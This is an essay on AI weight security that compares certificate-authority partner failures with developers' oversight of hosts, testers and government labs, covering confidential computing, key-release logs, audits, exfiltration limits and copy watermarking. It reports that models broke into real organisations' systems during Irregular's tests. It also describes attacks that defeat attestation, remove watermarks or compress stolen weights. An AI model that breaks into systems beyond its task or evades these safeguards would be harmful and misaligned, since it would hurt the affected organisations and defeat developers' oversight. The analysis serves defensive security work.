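Irregular used powerful models in its tests without holding their weights, much as CrossCert could get a certificate signed with Symantec's key without holding the key. Nobody appears to have published a comparison between Symantec's partners and the outsiders who use or hold frontier models, so the argument here is new and has had no published criticism.

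The closest published work draws on other fields. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (*Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026) look for lessons in food safety, consumer products, safety-critical engineering, aviation, penetration testing and financial auditing. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, 2025) study seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. A few researchers have applied one part of the certificate system, its public logs, to AI.

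### Which powers correspond

Symantec's four partners are comparable to outsiders with privileged model access, such as government testers, data-labelling contractors and the companies in Project Glasswing. The developer can usually see what these outsiders did and can close their accounts, as Symantec closed CrossCert's.

Customers in Symantec's GeoRoot programme, such as UniCredit, kept signing keys on their own premises, so they correspond to organisations that hold a copy of a model's weights. Symantec could not switch off UniCredit's machines, just as OpenAI cannot remotely switch off the copy of o3 at Los Alamos.

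The blog post *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have* proposes a CA redesign that relies on the same distinction between deciding what a key signs and holding the key. The registration authority and the signing key would run in separate protected environments, so the CA could change its rules for approving certificates without re-verifying the part that holds the key. The post takes its design from Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for running AI requests on servers that can prove which software they run.

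| Outsider's power | In Symantec's case | With frontier models | What the owner can do if the outsider fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells the service | CrossCert, after it lost its validation role | Microsoft, when Copilot passes requests to Claude | End the contract |
| Controls requests but not the key or weights | The four partners | AISI, Irregular, data-labelling vendors | Close the account and review any records it kept |
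| Holds a key or the weights | UniCredit and the other GeoRoot customers | AWS, Microsoft for OpenAI's models, Los Alamos | Symantec could revoke the subordinate CA; a developer has to rely on the holder to delete the files |

The match is looser than it appears in the table. UniCredit had its own signing key, which Symantec had certified, so Symantec could revoke UniCredit's subordinate CA without affecting anyone else's. But a cloud company receives a copy of the same weights the developer uses. Symantec would have taken a comparable risk only if it had given UniCredit a copy of one of Symantec's root keys.

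Privileged access can also cause harm more directly than a partner's account at Symantec could. A certificate that CrossCert wrongly approved was dangerous only if someone used it to deceive a browser. At Irregular, the models themselves broke into real organisations' systems, and closing the account could not undo the break-ins.

### What the two cases share

A partner's failure damages the company whose name is on the product. When models broke into real companies during Irregular's tests, the headlines named Gemini and Meta, and members of Congress sent their questions to Anthropic and Meta. This seems fair, since the developers chose the tester and supplied the models.

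When two organisations share work, each may also assume the other has covered part of it. Symantec ran two subordinate CAs for the Japanese telephone company NTT DoCoMo, but it grouped them with the CAs that customers ran themselves and left them out of its own audits. Symantec's staff vetted the applicants with audited software, but according to Mozilla, no audit covered the machines running these CAs until 2015–16. Anthropic and Irregular made a similar mistake when neither realised that the test machines were online.

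UniCredit could issue a certificate for any website, so an attacker who wanted one could have targeted UniCredit instead of a better-defended certificate authority. A thief who wants a model's weights can likewise target the least secure of the companies that hold them. As an invented example, suppose that four hosts each have a 1 per cent chance of losing the weights in a given year, and a fifth has a 10 per cent chance. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one host loses them is about 14 per cent. Bringing the fifth host up to the others' standard would cut this to about 5 per cent, while making the other four perfectly secure would only cut it to 10 per cent.

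The least secure host poses the most risk, although every additional host adds some. A developer can limit the damage by withholding its best models from hosts it trusts less. Symantec could similarly have restricted UniCredit's subordinate CA to the bank's own domains.

Nobody could tell from a certificate that Symantec's partner CrossCert had approved it. Similarly, someone who uses Claude through another company's app usually can't tell whose machines are running it. But Symantec could look up which partner had approved a certificate. If stolen weights appeared online, the developer might not know which host they came from, because every host's files might be identical.

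Certificate issuers and cloud companies that host model weights both face commercial pressure. Serrano, Hadan and Camp examined more than 1,300 instances of CA behaviour and found several CAs whose business models favoured issuing certificates over following the rules. Symantec's partners, as resellers, had a similar incentive. A cloud company earns more when customers use a model more. That gives it a reason to copy the weights to more data centres and to put new capacity into service quickly, but no reason to leak the weights.

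### Revocation works for access but not for copies

An AI developer can withdraw access to a model quickly, as Anthropic did in June 2026. The US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, and the company had to disable both models for all its customers to make sure it complied. Its other models stayed available.

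A hosted model resembles a certificate in this respect, because a user has to return to someone else's machine each time. But if a thief had already copied the weights of Mythos 5, the order would not have affected that copy.

Muffett, a critic of weight security, offers an analogy that fits this problem better than certificates do. *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless* compares protecting weights to past attempts to control Unix source code, the spread of cryptography, and the copying of music and films. Muffett watched all three attempts fail and expects protecting weights to become less important.

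Muffett is right that owners can't recall copies once they spread, but protecting the weights may still be worthwhile. Millions of people had copies of popular songs, while far fewer organisations hold the weights of a leading closed model, and no theft of such weights is publicly known. Even delaying attackers' access could be valuable, because it would give the partners in Project Glasswing more time to fix their software.

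### Why a public log would not reveal a theft

Ayer could find CrossCert's test certificates because Symantec had to log them. Browser makers can insist on logging because a certificate is of little use unless browsers accept it. But a thief can run a stolen model in secret and has no reason to report the copy.

A developer could publish a hash of its weights, a short fingerprint calculated from the files. Someone who holds the weights could then check which version they have, but a tester who only sends questions to the model could not, because calculating the hash requires the files. The hash also doesn't show how many copies exist or who has them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, argues that identifying a model does not establish that it is trustworthy.

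Logs are more promising for recording what a model does. *Right to History* (2026) applies the method behind Certificate Transparency to the actions of AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer. The log combines the hashes of all its entries into a single value, so changing an old entry also changes that value, and others can detect it. Checking such a log takes little data. The paper cites earlier work in which a proof for a log of 80 million events took up 3 kilobytes.

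A log like this might have helped establish what the models did at Irregular or AISI. It would protect much less against a host's own engineers, who might copy the weights without using the software that keeps the log.

### What a 3 per cent sample can catch

Under the Baseline Requirements, CAs must recheck 3 per cent of the certificates that some partners verify. Sampling like this is good at catching repeated bad practice but bad at catching a single theft.

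If a reviewer examines a random fraction *f* of all recorded events, each bad event has a 1 − *f* chance of escaping review. With *k* bad events, the chance that all escape is about (1 − *f*)ᵏ, so the chance of catching at least one is about 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

| Bad events (*k*) | Example | Chance of catching at least one with a 3% sample | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 127 | CrossCert's test certificates | 98% | 2.3% |
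| 7 | Test runs at Irregular in which Claude broke into real systems | 19% | 35% |
| 1 | One theft of weights | 3% | 95% |

A certificate authority can learn a lot about a careless partner from a small sample. If the partner makes the same mistake a hundred times, the reviewer only has to find one instance to start an investigation. A theft of weights may happen only once, so a reviewer who wants to be fairly sure of catching it has to examine almost everything.

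The calculation assumes that the reviewer chooses events at random and recognises every bad event they review, and that the records include every bad event. It also treats CrossCert's 127 certificates as a single pool, although CrossCert issued 21 of them years before the rest.

These assumptions are reasonable for CrossCert. Symantec's systems recorded every certificate, and most of the 127 listed "test" as the company name. If the reviewer recognised only half of the bad certificates, the chance of catching at least one would still be 85 per cent. At the same recognition rate, the chance of catching a single theft of model weights would be 1.5 per cent.

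A thief would also try to hide the theft. Brundage and colleagues point out that financial audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. An engineer who is allowed to move weights between servers could make the theft look like routine work or delete the record of it, so even a complete review might find nothing.

A developer can improve the odds of catching a theft by limiting the speed of the connection. At one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte file takes about 278 hours to copy. If the system records its outgoing traffic hour by hour, and a reviewer promptly examines a random 3 per cent of those hours, the reviewer has about a 52 per cent chance of seeing part of the theft on the first day, when the thief has less than a tenth of the file. By the time the copy is complete, the chance is above 99.9 per cent.

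Reviewing records only works against a thief who has to copy the weights over a slow connection. Someone inside the data centre with a portable drive might leave one suspicious record or none. The review also has to happen while the copying is under way. Symantec could still have revoked CrossCert's certificates after a quarterly review, but a developer that discovers a theft three months later is too late to stop it.

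### Who could punish a failure?

Google could make Symantec change without a court or a new law because Chrome checks a site's certificate whenever it opens an encrypted connection. No comparable software checks whether a developer has kept an AI model's weights safe before people use the model.

The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the closest AI equivalent to a browser's distrust of a CA, but a government imposed it and followed a very different process. Google explained its complaints against Symantec, invited comments and phased in the sanction over more than a year. The US government's letter to Anthropic gave no details of its security concern, and the order took effect the same evening. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company reviewed a demonstration that had found only a few minor, already known software flaws. The government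 and AISI had helped test those safeguards before the model's release.

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government and help develop standards for future models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

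The order rested on export controls, which governments designed to keep technology from foreigners, and was not a response to a partner's failure. It shows that a government can suspend a model overnight, but not that any government routinely checks who holds the weights or has a set penalty for a developer whose partner loses them.

An industry body could set common rules, as the CA/Browser Forum does for CAs. Mitch and colleagues describe a voluntary programme that would certify AI developers' security and could suspend or decertify those that fall short. They rate likely compliance as medium-low, because developers would have little to lose except their reputations. The Forum is voluntary too, but browser makers reject CAs that break its rules. Large cloud companies could perhaps enforce rules for AI in a similar way, by refusing to host developers with poor security, but they are also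 the partners that most need supervision.

AI developers write many of the rules they follow. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that laws and bills on frontier AI repeatedly require developers to adopt and update their own safety frameworks. Symantec also published its own practice statement, but it had to meet the Baseline Requirements too, which it could not rewrite alone.

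Browsers also judged Symantec on their users' behalf, and other CAs stayed in business. AI customers have no one to judge developers for them, so one developer's failure could make them distrust the others. Brundage and colleagues give an example from food safety. After one Chinese company sold contaminated baby formula in 2008, consumers distrusted Chinese milk in general for at least a decade.

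### Partners the developer cannot easily overrule

Symantec had far more power over CrossCert than Anthropic has over Amazon or Google. Symantec disabled CrossCert's account in an evening. Anthropic could not quickly replace the computing capacity that Amazon and Google provide, and both companies have invested in Anthropic and develop competing models. Microsoft is in a similar position with OpenAI.

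Large partners can be careful. In the GeoRoot program, Google and Apple submitted proper audits while the much smaller UniCredit did not, and Google probably has better security engineers than most of the developers whose models it hosts. But a partner that competes with the developer could use stolen weights to improve its own models, which is why the dispute over Anthropic's definition of insiders concerned cloud companies in particular. CrossCert had no comparable reason to steal from Symantec.

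A developer can use several cloud companies so that it can leave one of them. Anthropic has divided its computing this way, but each added supplier is another place from which someone could steal the weights.

Aviation is a closer parallel for this imbalance. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees certify much of the company's work on the agency's behalf. By the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing was certifying 96 per cent of the aircraft's parts, according to Brundage and colleagues. Two of these aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people in total. In internal surveys, 39 per cent of respondents perceived undue pressure from management, and 29 per cent feared consequences if they reported safety concerns.

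Brundage and colleagues conclude that overseers without their own technical expertise may end up approving whatever the company decides. Anthropic has plenty of technical staff, but AWS still knows far more about how its own servers work. Anthropic also lacks the FAA's legal authority to ground an unsafe product.

Government partners may have good reasons to refuse an inspection. AISI's test questions can be sensitive, and Los Alamos cannot easily give OpenAI's staff free access to a classified network. Symantec took on a similar risk when it cross-signed the US government's Federal PKI. Mozilla noted that Symantec had "no way of knowing or controlling" whether that system was issuing EV certificates under Symantec's identifier. But Symantec could end browsers' trust in the whole system by letting the cross-signature expire, and it eventually did.

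AI developers have some leverage over AISI and CAISI, which cannot demand a model. A developer can pause testing, as Anthropic did after the break-ins. It may be harder for a developer to insist on conditions with the US government, which can also suspend the developer's products. Withholding future models gives a developer even less control over a government body that already holds weights. For example, OpenAI could refuse to send Los Alamos a newer model, but the laboratory would still have o3.

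## What would stronger oversight of partners require?

A developer cannot recall a copy of its weights, so it has to set up most of its controls on a partner before the partner receives the weights. The table pairs failures from the earlier cases with measures that might have prevented them or limited the damage.

| What went wrong | Measure for model weights | Is it ready? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
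| Symantec left UniCredit out when it told Mozilla about its intermediate CAs | A list of what every outside party can do | Yes | Staff time |
| Symantec could not switch off UniCredit's key | Encrypted weights that only approved software can unlock | Partly; weak against physical attacks | Some computing capacity |
| Nobody at Symantec read the log of CrossCert's overrides | A log of every unlocking, kept by the developer | Yes, once the weights are encrypted this way | Low |
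| Nothing in a certificate identified CrossCert | A different hidden mark in each host's copy | Still research | Low |
| Auditors left out some of the CAs that CrossCert used | Audits that cover every host | Yes, if hosts agree | Fees and access |
| Certsuperior's bad audit did not affect Symantec's own | A host's failed audit counts against the developer | Needs a contract or a law | Possible loss of a host |
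| Replacing Symantec's certificates took more than a year | A rehearsed plan for leaving a host | Partly | Spare capacity |

### Listing parties by what they can do

The danger a partner poses depends on what it can do, but developers tend to sort partners by contract, as hosts, resellers or testers. A useful inventory would record whether each outside party can read the weights, start a server that loads them, change the software that handles them, or use a model with the safeguards off. Such an inventory would have shown that about 50,000 people at Anthropic's data-labelling vendors could use a model with the safeguards off.

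Someone has to test partners' answers. At Irregular, trying to open a web page from a test machine would have shown that the machine was online.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the best-protected AI systems, asks developers to keep an inventory of suppliers ranked by how critical they are. Developers would also have to pass their security requirements down to subcontractors and look into those companies' own suppliers. A cloud company may rent buildings or hire maintenance staff from firms the AI developer has never heard of. The register in the EU's Code of Practice is narrower, since it would not include a tester who only sends questions to a model.

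### How confidential computing works

A contract forbids a host to copy the weights. Confidential computing tries to make copying impossible, by having the server's hardware keep data encrypted in memory and prove which software is running. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a design. (Pattern Labs is the security company now called Irregular, and this is the paper that Habryka cited against Anthropic.) It works roughly as follows:

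1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the host only the encrypted files.
2. The host starts a protected environment on one of its servers. The hardware stops everything else on the machine, including the operating system, from reading that environment's memory, and turns off debugging tools.
3. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software in the environment and signs a statement containing it. This is called attestation. The statement also includes a temporary public key, whose private half stays inside the environment.
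4. A separate key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one the developer approved.
5. If they match, the service encrypts the key to the weights with the temporary public key and sends it back. Only the protected environment can open it.
6. The software decrypts the weights inside the environment and passes them to the accelerator chips over an encrypted connection.

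If a host's engineer changes the software, the fingerprint changes and the key service does not release the key. The host can still store, move and back up the encrypted files, but it cannot decrypt them without the key.

The security of the weights depends heavily on who runs the key service and where. The cloud company's own service is the most convenient choice, but a thief who took over the developer's administrator account there could rewrite the access rules and decrypt the weights. The developer can instead run the service on its own machines, but it must then build the service securely and reach it over an outside network. It can also put the service inside the protected environment so that the key never leaves. This is hard to engineer, but according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the two highest security levels in RAND's 2024 report effectively require it.

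The approved software matters just as much. Attestation proves what code the machine loaded, not that the code is correct (*AMD SEV-SNP*, 2026). A host that built the software alone could add a function that copies the weights out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want both companies to be able to read the source code. Ideally, each would also build the program separately and check that the results match.

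Companies already sell parts of this. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a hosted service that uses confidential computing to prevent the infrastructure provider from accessing customers' data. A reference design from Nvidia is meant to let a developer keep exclusive control of its weights on a customer's premises. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a specification from the company OPAQUE that also lets a developer withdraw access later. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on real Nvidia, AMD and Intel hardware, but the public demonstration uses made-up evidence and skips the cryptographic check of the accelerator, so developers can use it to test only the logic.

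The slowdown can be small. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a loss of about 1 to 3 per cent when a well-configured server answered users' requests. Unadjusted software lost 30 to 40 per cent in some set-ups, and training lost 10 to 13 per cent. Both work for the vendor Confidential.ai, and they tested a single machine with eight accelerators, so their figures leave out traffic between machines. If the capacity that Anthropic rents from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month suffered the same losses, they would be worth about $12 million to $38 million a month for serving models and $125 million to $163 million for training. Both sums are large, but the serving cost looks bearable for a company that size.

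### Physical attacks and the limits of accelerators

Confidential computing protects least against whoever owns the building where the servers run. Until the key changes, server processors always encrypt the same data in the same memory location to the same result. An attacker who fits a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module can watch for repeated patterns and work out secrets from them. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, explains that a real fix requires new processor hardware and does not expect one soon.

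A newer attack, DDRop, interferes with the memory as well as watching it. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the attack uses a circuit board that costs under $200 to build. The board silently discards some of the processor's writes, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. On an up-to-date Intel system, the researchers could alter the fingerprint that a protected environment reports. An attacker-controlled machine could then pass the check in step 4 and receive the key.

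DDRop requires control of the server's software and brief physical access, both of which a cloud company has and most thieves lack. KU Leuven (2025), whose researchers took part in an earlier attack of this kind, cited data-centre maintenance staff as an example of people who could carry it out without leaving a trace. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix for one such attack because physical attacks are out of scope for its product.

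Some weaknesses can be exploited without physically tampering with the hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack that uses only software to extract a root secret from an older AMD server chip. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could divert a client's connection to a compromised machine after the client had checked a genuine one.

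Sakurai proposes adapting the technology of web certificates. A cloud company would set up a private certificate authority and sign a certificate for the unique number of each of its processors. The developer's key service would release keys only to processors with a valid certificate, and the cloud company could revoke the certificates of machines it sold or lost. This adds a few milliseconds to each check. It would stop an outsider from passing off their own machine as one of Amazon's. But Sakurai leaves out attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines, so the scheme doesn't address the case Habryka raised, in which Amazon itself is the attacker.

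The accelerators, which hold the weights while a model runs, raise further doubts. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Nvidia's H100 chips encrypted neither their memory nor the links between chips. Sources disagree about the newer Blackwell generation. The same paper says Blackwell encrypts both, and Asad and Grunseid also describe the weights as encrypted in the chip's memory. *CloakLM* (2026) says the chip restricts who can read its memory but stores the weights there unencrypted. Thiergart and colleagues add that Blackwell relies on the main processor's protected environment for some of its security, so a successful attack on the processor may expose the accelerator too.

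Confidential computing would still be a large improvement on an ordinary server, where an administrator with the right password may be able to read the weights without touching the machine. With confidential computing, a thief at the host would have to open the machine and attach equipment to it, probably under cameras. That leaves fewer people for a developer to worry about, though a determined host could still have its own technicians do it.

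### What has followed RAND's 2024 report

The field takes its terms from a 2024 report by Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation. The report identified 38 ways to attack model weights and defined five security levels, from SL1, meant to stop amateurs, to SL5, meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. For SL4 and SL5, it recommended confidential computing with three conditions. The protected environment must resist physical attacks, must generate and keep the key to the weights, and must run only software that someone has specified, audited and signed in advance. Intel's and AMD's current server processors don't meet the first condition.

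In July 2026, RAND extended the approach from weights to research know-how, with 44 kinds of attack and another five levels. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the 2024 report's first author, also called for a national sprint towards SL5.

The most detailed successor on weights is a draft by Thiergart and colleagues at the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit. They plan for an attacker with a thousand skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Their first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as changes to buildings and chips. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but this doesn't commit either company to the result.

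The central proposal is the "weight enclave", a group of machines in one building that has no connection to the internet and runs only approved code. Nobody may enter the secure area alone. A hardware limit on outgoing data slows a thief who defeats every other defence. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted drives.

Such a limit would make it hard to serve a popular product. For a one-terabyte model to take a year to copy, the limit would have to be about 32 kilobytes per second. At four bytes per word fragment, that allows 8,000 fragments per second, enough for about 160 simultaneous conversations at 50 fragments per second each. A thief could also compress the weights first, a danger that *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) describes. If a thief could compress the file to a tenth of its size, copying it would take about five weeks.

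Thiergart and colleagues designed their enclave for a developer whose models do AI research internally. It is therefore a poor template for Amazon Bedrock, which exists to serve the public. Developers could still require hosts to adopt parts of it, including the two-person rule, the restriction to approved code and a looser version of its speed limits. Developers could also keep their most capable models off public services and inside such enclaves.

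In the draft, Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private companies can vet staff well enough to keep out a foreign state's agents, and think government help may be necessary. A developer that cannot fully vet its own employees will have even more trouble vetting those of a partner that hosts its weights.

### Reading the log and marking the copies

Confidential computing also helps the developer monitor the host. A server needs the key each time it starts, so if the developer runs the key service, it will have a record of every start, which the host cannot edit. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging requests for the key to find illicit ones. For especially dangerous models, they suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server has to load the weights.

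A developer could compare the log with the host's list of planned server starts. Starts are far rarer than users' messages, so software could check every entry, whereas a 3 per cent sample would probably miss a single theft. An auditor should be able to read the same log directly from the key service. A named person should also be responsible for reading it, because having a log of CrossCert's overrides was not enough for Symantec.

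The log cannot show that someone has copied weights from a running server. If the copy later turns up elsewhere, a hidden mark could reveal which host it came from. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* tests one such marking method. In simplified form, the developer picks *R* weights at random and shifts each up or down by a tiny amount γ, following a secret pattern of pluses and minuses. To test a suspect copy, the developer multiplies each of those weights by its sign in the pattern and adds up the results.

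In an unmarked model the terms mostly cancel, leaving a random total of around σ√*R*, where σ is the typical spread of the weights. In a marked model the nudges, each of size γ, add up to *R*γ. With γ set at 6σ/√*R*, as in the paper, they total 6σ√*R*, six times the random total, which would almost never happen by chance. If *R* is a million, each nudge is only 0.6 per cent of σ, too small to affect the model's answers much.

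Computing the mark took a tenth of a second, and it is designed to stay readable after further training. But the paper did not test whether a thief could remove it deliberately. A thief with copies from two hosts could compare them and alter the places where they differ to obscure the marks. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) addresses models with several licensees, so researchers are at least working on separate marks.

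If a thief sells only access to the stolen model, the developer cannot inspect its weights. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) surveys another kind of mark, in which the developer trains the model to give a particular answer to a secret phrase. The developer can then test a suspicious service by entering the phrase. A thief may be able to defeat this test by filtering the model's answers or training the model further.

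Marking each partner's copy of the weights takes so little effort that developers might as well do it, but the marks only help if a stolen copy is found. They may be most useful as a deterrent, since an engineer who knows that a copy would be traceable to one company has a reason not to post it online.

### Audits that cover every host

Symantec's experience is a fair argument against relying on audits at all. CrossCert and Certisur received clean reports while other audits were missing, and one auditor sampled only 25 certificates in a year. An AI developer could fix some of these faults by basing the audit's scope on its inventory of places that hold weights, so that the auditor would either examine each one or list it as excluded. The auditor, rather than the host, would choose which sites to visit.

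Audits are poor at catching one careful thief, but they can establish whether the weights are encrypted, who can approve a new fingerprint, and whether the key service rejects altered software. An auditor can test these at any time because they are standing arrangements.

It helps if auditors test security controls as well as read documents. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires regular exfiltration tests, in which someone tries to get data out. An auditor could place a dummy file the size of the model on a host's server, try to remove it and see whether anyone notices. Under the draft standard, developers also test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, to confirm that the rest of the server cannot read the chips' memory and that the chips reject unsigned code.

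CrossCert's budget limited what its auditor could sample, and an AI developer or host that pays for its own audit has the same temptation to limit it. Brundage and colleagues, who propose graded levels of assurance for audits of AI developers, discuss alternatives to having the audited company pay. Several developers that use the same cloud company could share one auditor, which would spread the cost and make it harder for any one of them to narrow the audit's scope.

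An audit also needs consequences. The simplest rule would let a developer claim a security level for a model only if every host of that model meets it. If a host failed its audit, the developer would have to move the model elsewhere, lower its claim, or disclose the fault and give a date for fixing it. Symantec's decision to give Certsuperior 90 days might have been defensible if Mozilla had known about it.

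This rule could make developers prefer lenient auditors, or avoid asking questions whose answers would hurt them. A fixed audit scope and a duty to report failures would reduce that danger but not remove it. The rule would also make a developer already short of computing capacity stop using some of it.

### Leaving a host

With a key service, a developer can begin to withdraw a model by refusing new keys to the host. Servers already running would still have the weights in memory, so the approved software should request permission again at short intervals, perhaps daily, and erase the weights if it gets no answer. Use of the weights would then depend partly on continued approval, which is what makes certificates revocable, but this would not affect copies that someone had already extracted.

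Customers need another host they can move to. If one host carries a quarter of a model's traffic, the others need a third more capacity to absorb that traffic (0.25 ÷ 0.75). Keeping that much capacity idle would be very costly, so a realistic plan would specify in advance which customers get priority and which can use a smaller model for a while.

A developer could rehearse cutting off a host by doing so in one region and timing how long the last server takes to stop. When Anthropic shut down two models in June, customers lost access, but the shutdown did not test whether a host had erased its model files.

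A laboratory like Los Alamos would have to host the key service itself, because its classified machines cannot contact one on the internet. Permissions could perhaps expire unless an OpenAI employee with a security clearance renews them in person. The government might well reject a system that lets a supplier turn off a machine used for nuclear weapons research.

### Would hosts and governments agree?

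Developers can reasonably worry that publishing details of their hosts would guide thieves to the weakest one, so they could publish only how many hosts hold a model's weights, which level each host met and who checked it. An auditor and a regulator would also receive the hosts' locations and faults. Symantec could likewise have published the number of overrides without revealing its list of risky words.

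Cloud companies may refuse stronger oversight, and a developer that needs their capacity cannot easily insist on it. But the companies have reasons to cooperate. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already sell forms of confidential computing, and AWS has paid for an outside review of Nitro. A common standard would also spare them a separate inspection by every developer. Smaller hosts have less power to refuse because they compete for these contracts.

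Governments are harder to persuade to accept inspections, because an inspector might see secrets. The federally funded research centres that Liu proposed as model testers in the Federation of American Scientists article could probably assess a government site without letting a developer's employees in, since they already have secure facilities and technical staff. The developer would receive the centre's conclusion but not the evidence. It should want more than that from a commercial host, but OpenAI has disclosed less about Los Alamos.

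Liu also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to new models. Companies currently have no public standard to meet, and outsiders cannot tell why the government chose one partner over another.

### Who could play the browsers' part?

With confidential computing, a developer's key service can reject a host each time a server starts, much as a browser can reject a certificate. The chip makers then act like CAs, because the key service accepts a server's statement only if its signature traces back to Intel, AMD or Nvidia. A secret stolen from a chip could therefore do the same kind of damage as a stolen CA key. As Pogorelec notes, a valid signature does not show whether an attacker has stolen the key that made it.

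That arrangement supervises hosts, but leaves open who would refuse a developer that hosts its weights carelessly. The candidates all have serious drawbacks.

**Large customers** could demand proof before they sign a contract, but most care far more about their own data than about the model's weights. A bank, for example, loses little if someone steals Claude. The US government, however, has reason to care about both. It already requires cloud services to pass an assessment called FedRAMP before agencies use them, and it could add a condition on weights, though it would then be judging companies whose models it also holds.

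**Insurers** can make security a condition of cover, and unlike customers, they lose money directly if a developer makes a claim. But they set prices from past losses, and no theft of a frontier model's weights is publicly known. The worst harm would also fall on strangers and might far exceed any policy's payout, so an insurer has no reason to price all of it.

**Cloud companies** could refuse to host a developer whose other hosts were insecure. They could act faster than any other candidate, but they would be judging their competitors, which would invite the kind of suspicion Google faced over Symantec.

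**Regulators** have the clearest authority but are the slowest to act. The European Commission already has powers over developers, and could ask for each developer's register of hosts, compare it with the audits and name the developers with gaps. It is therefore the most plausible candidate for now, if it can hire people who understand the servers well enough to question Amazon's engineers.
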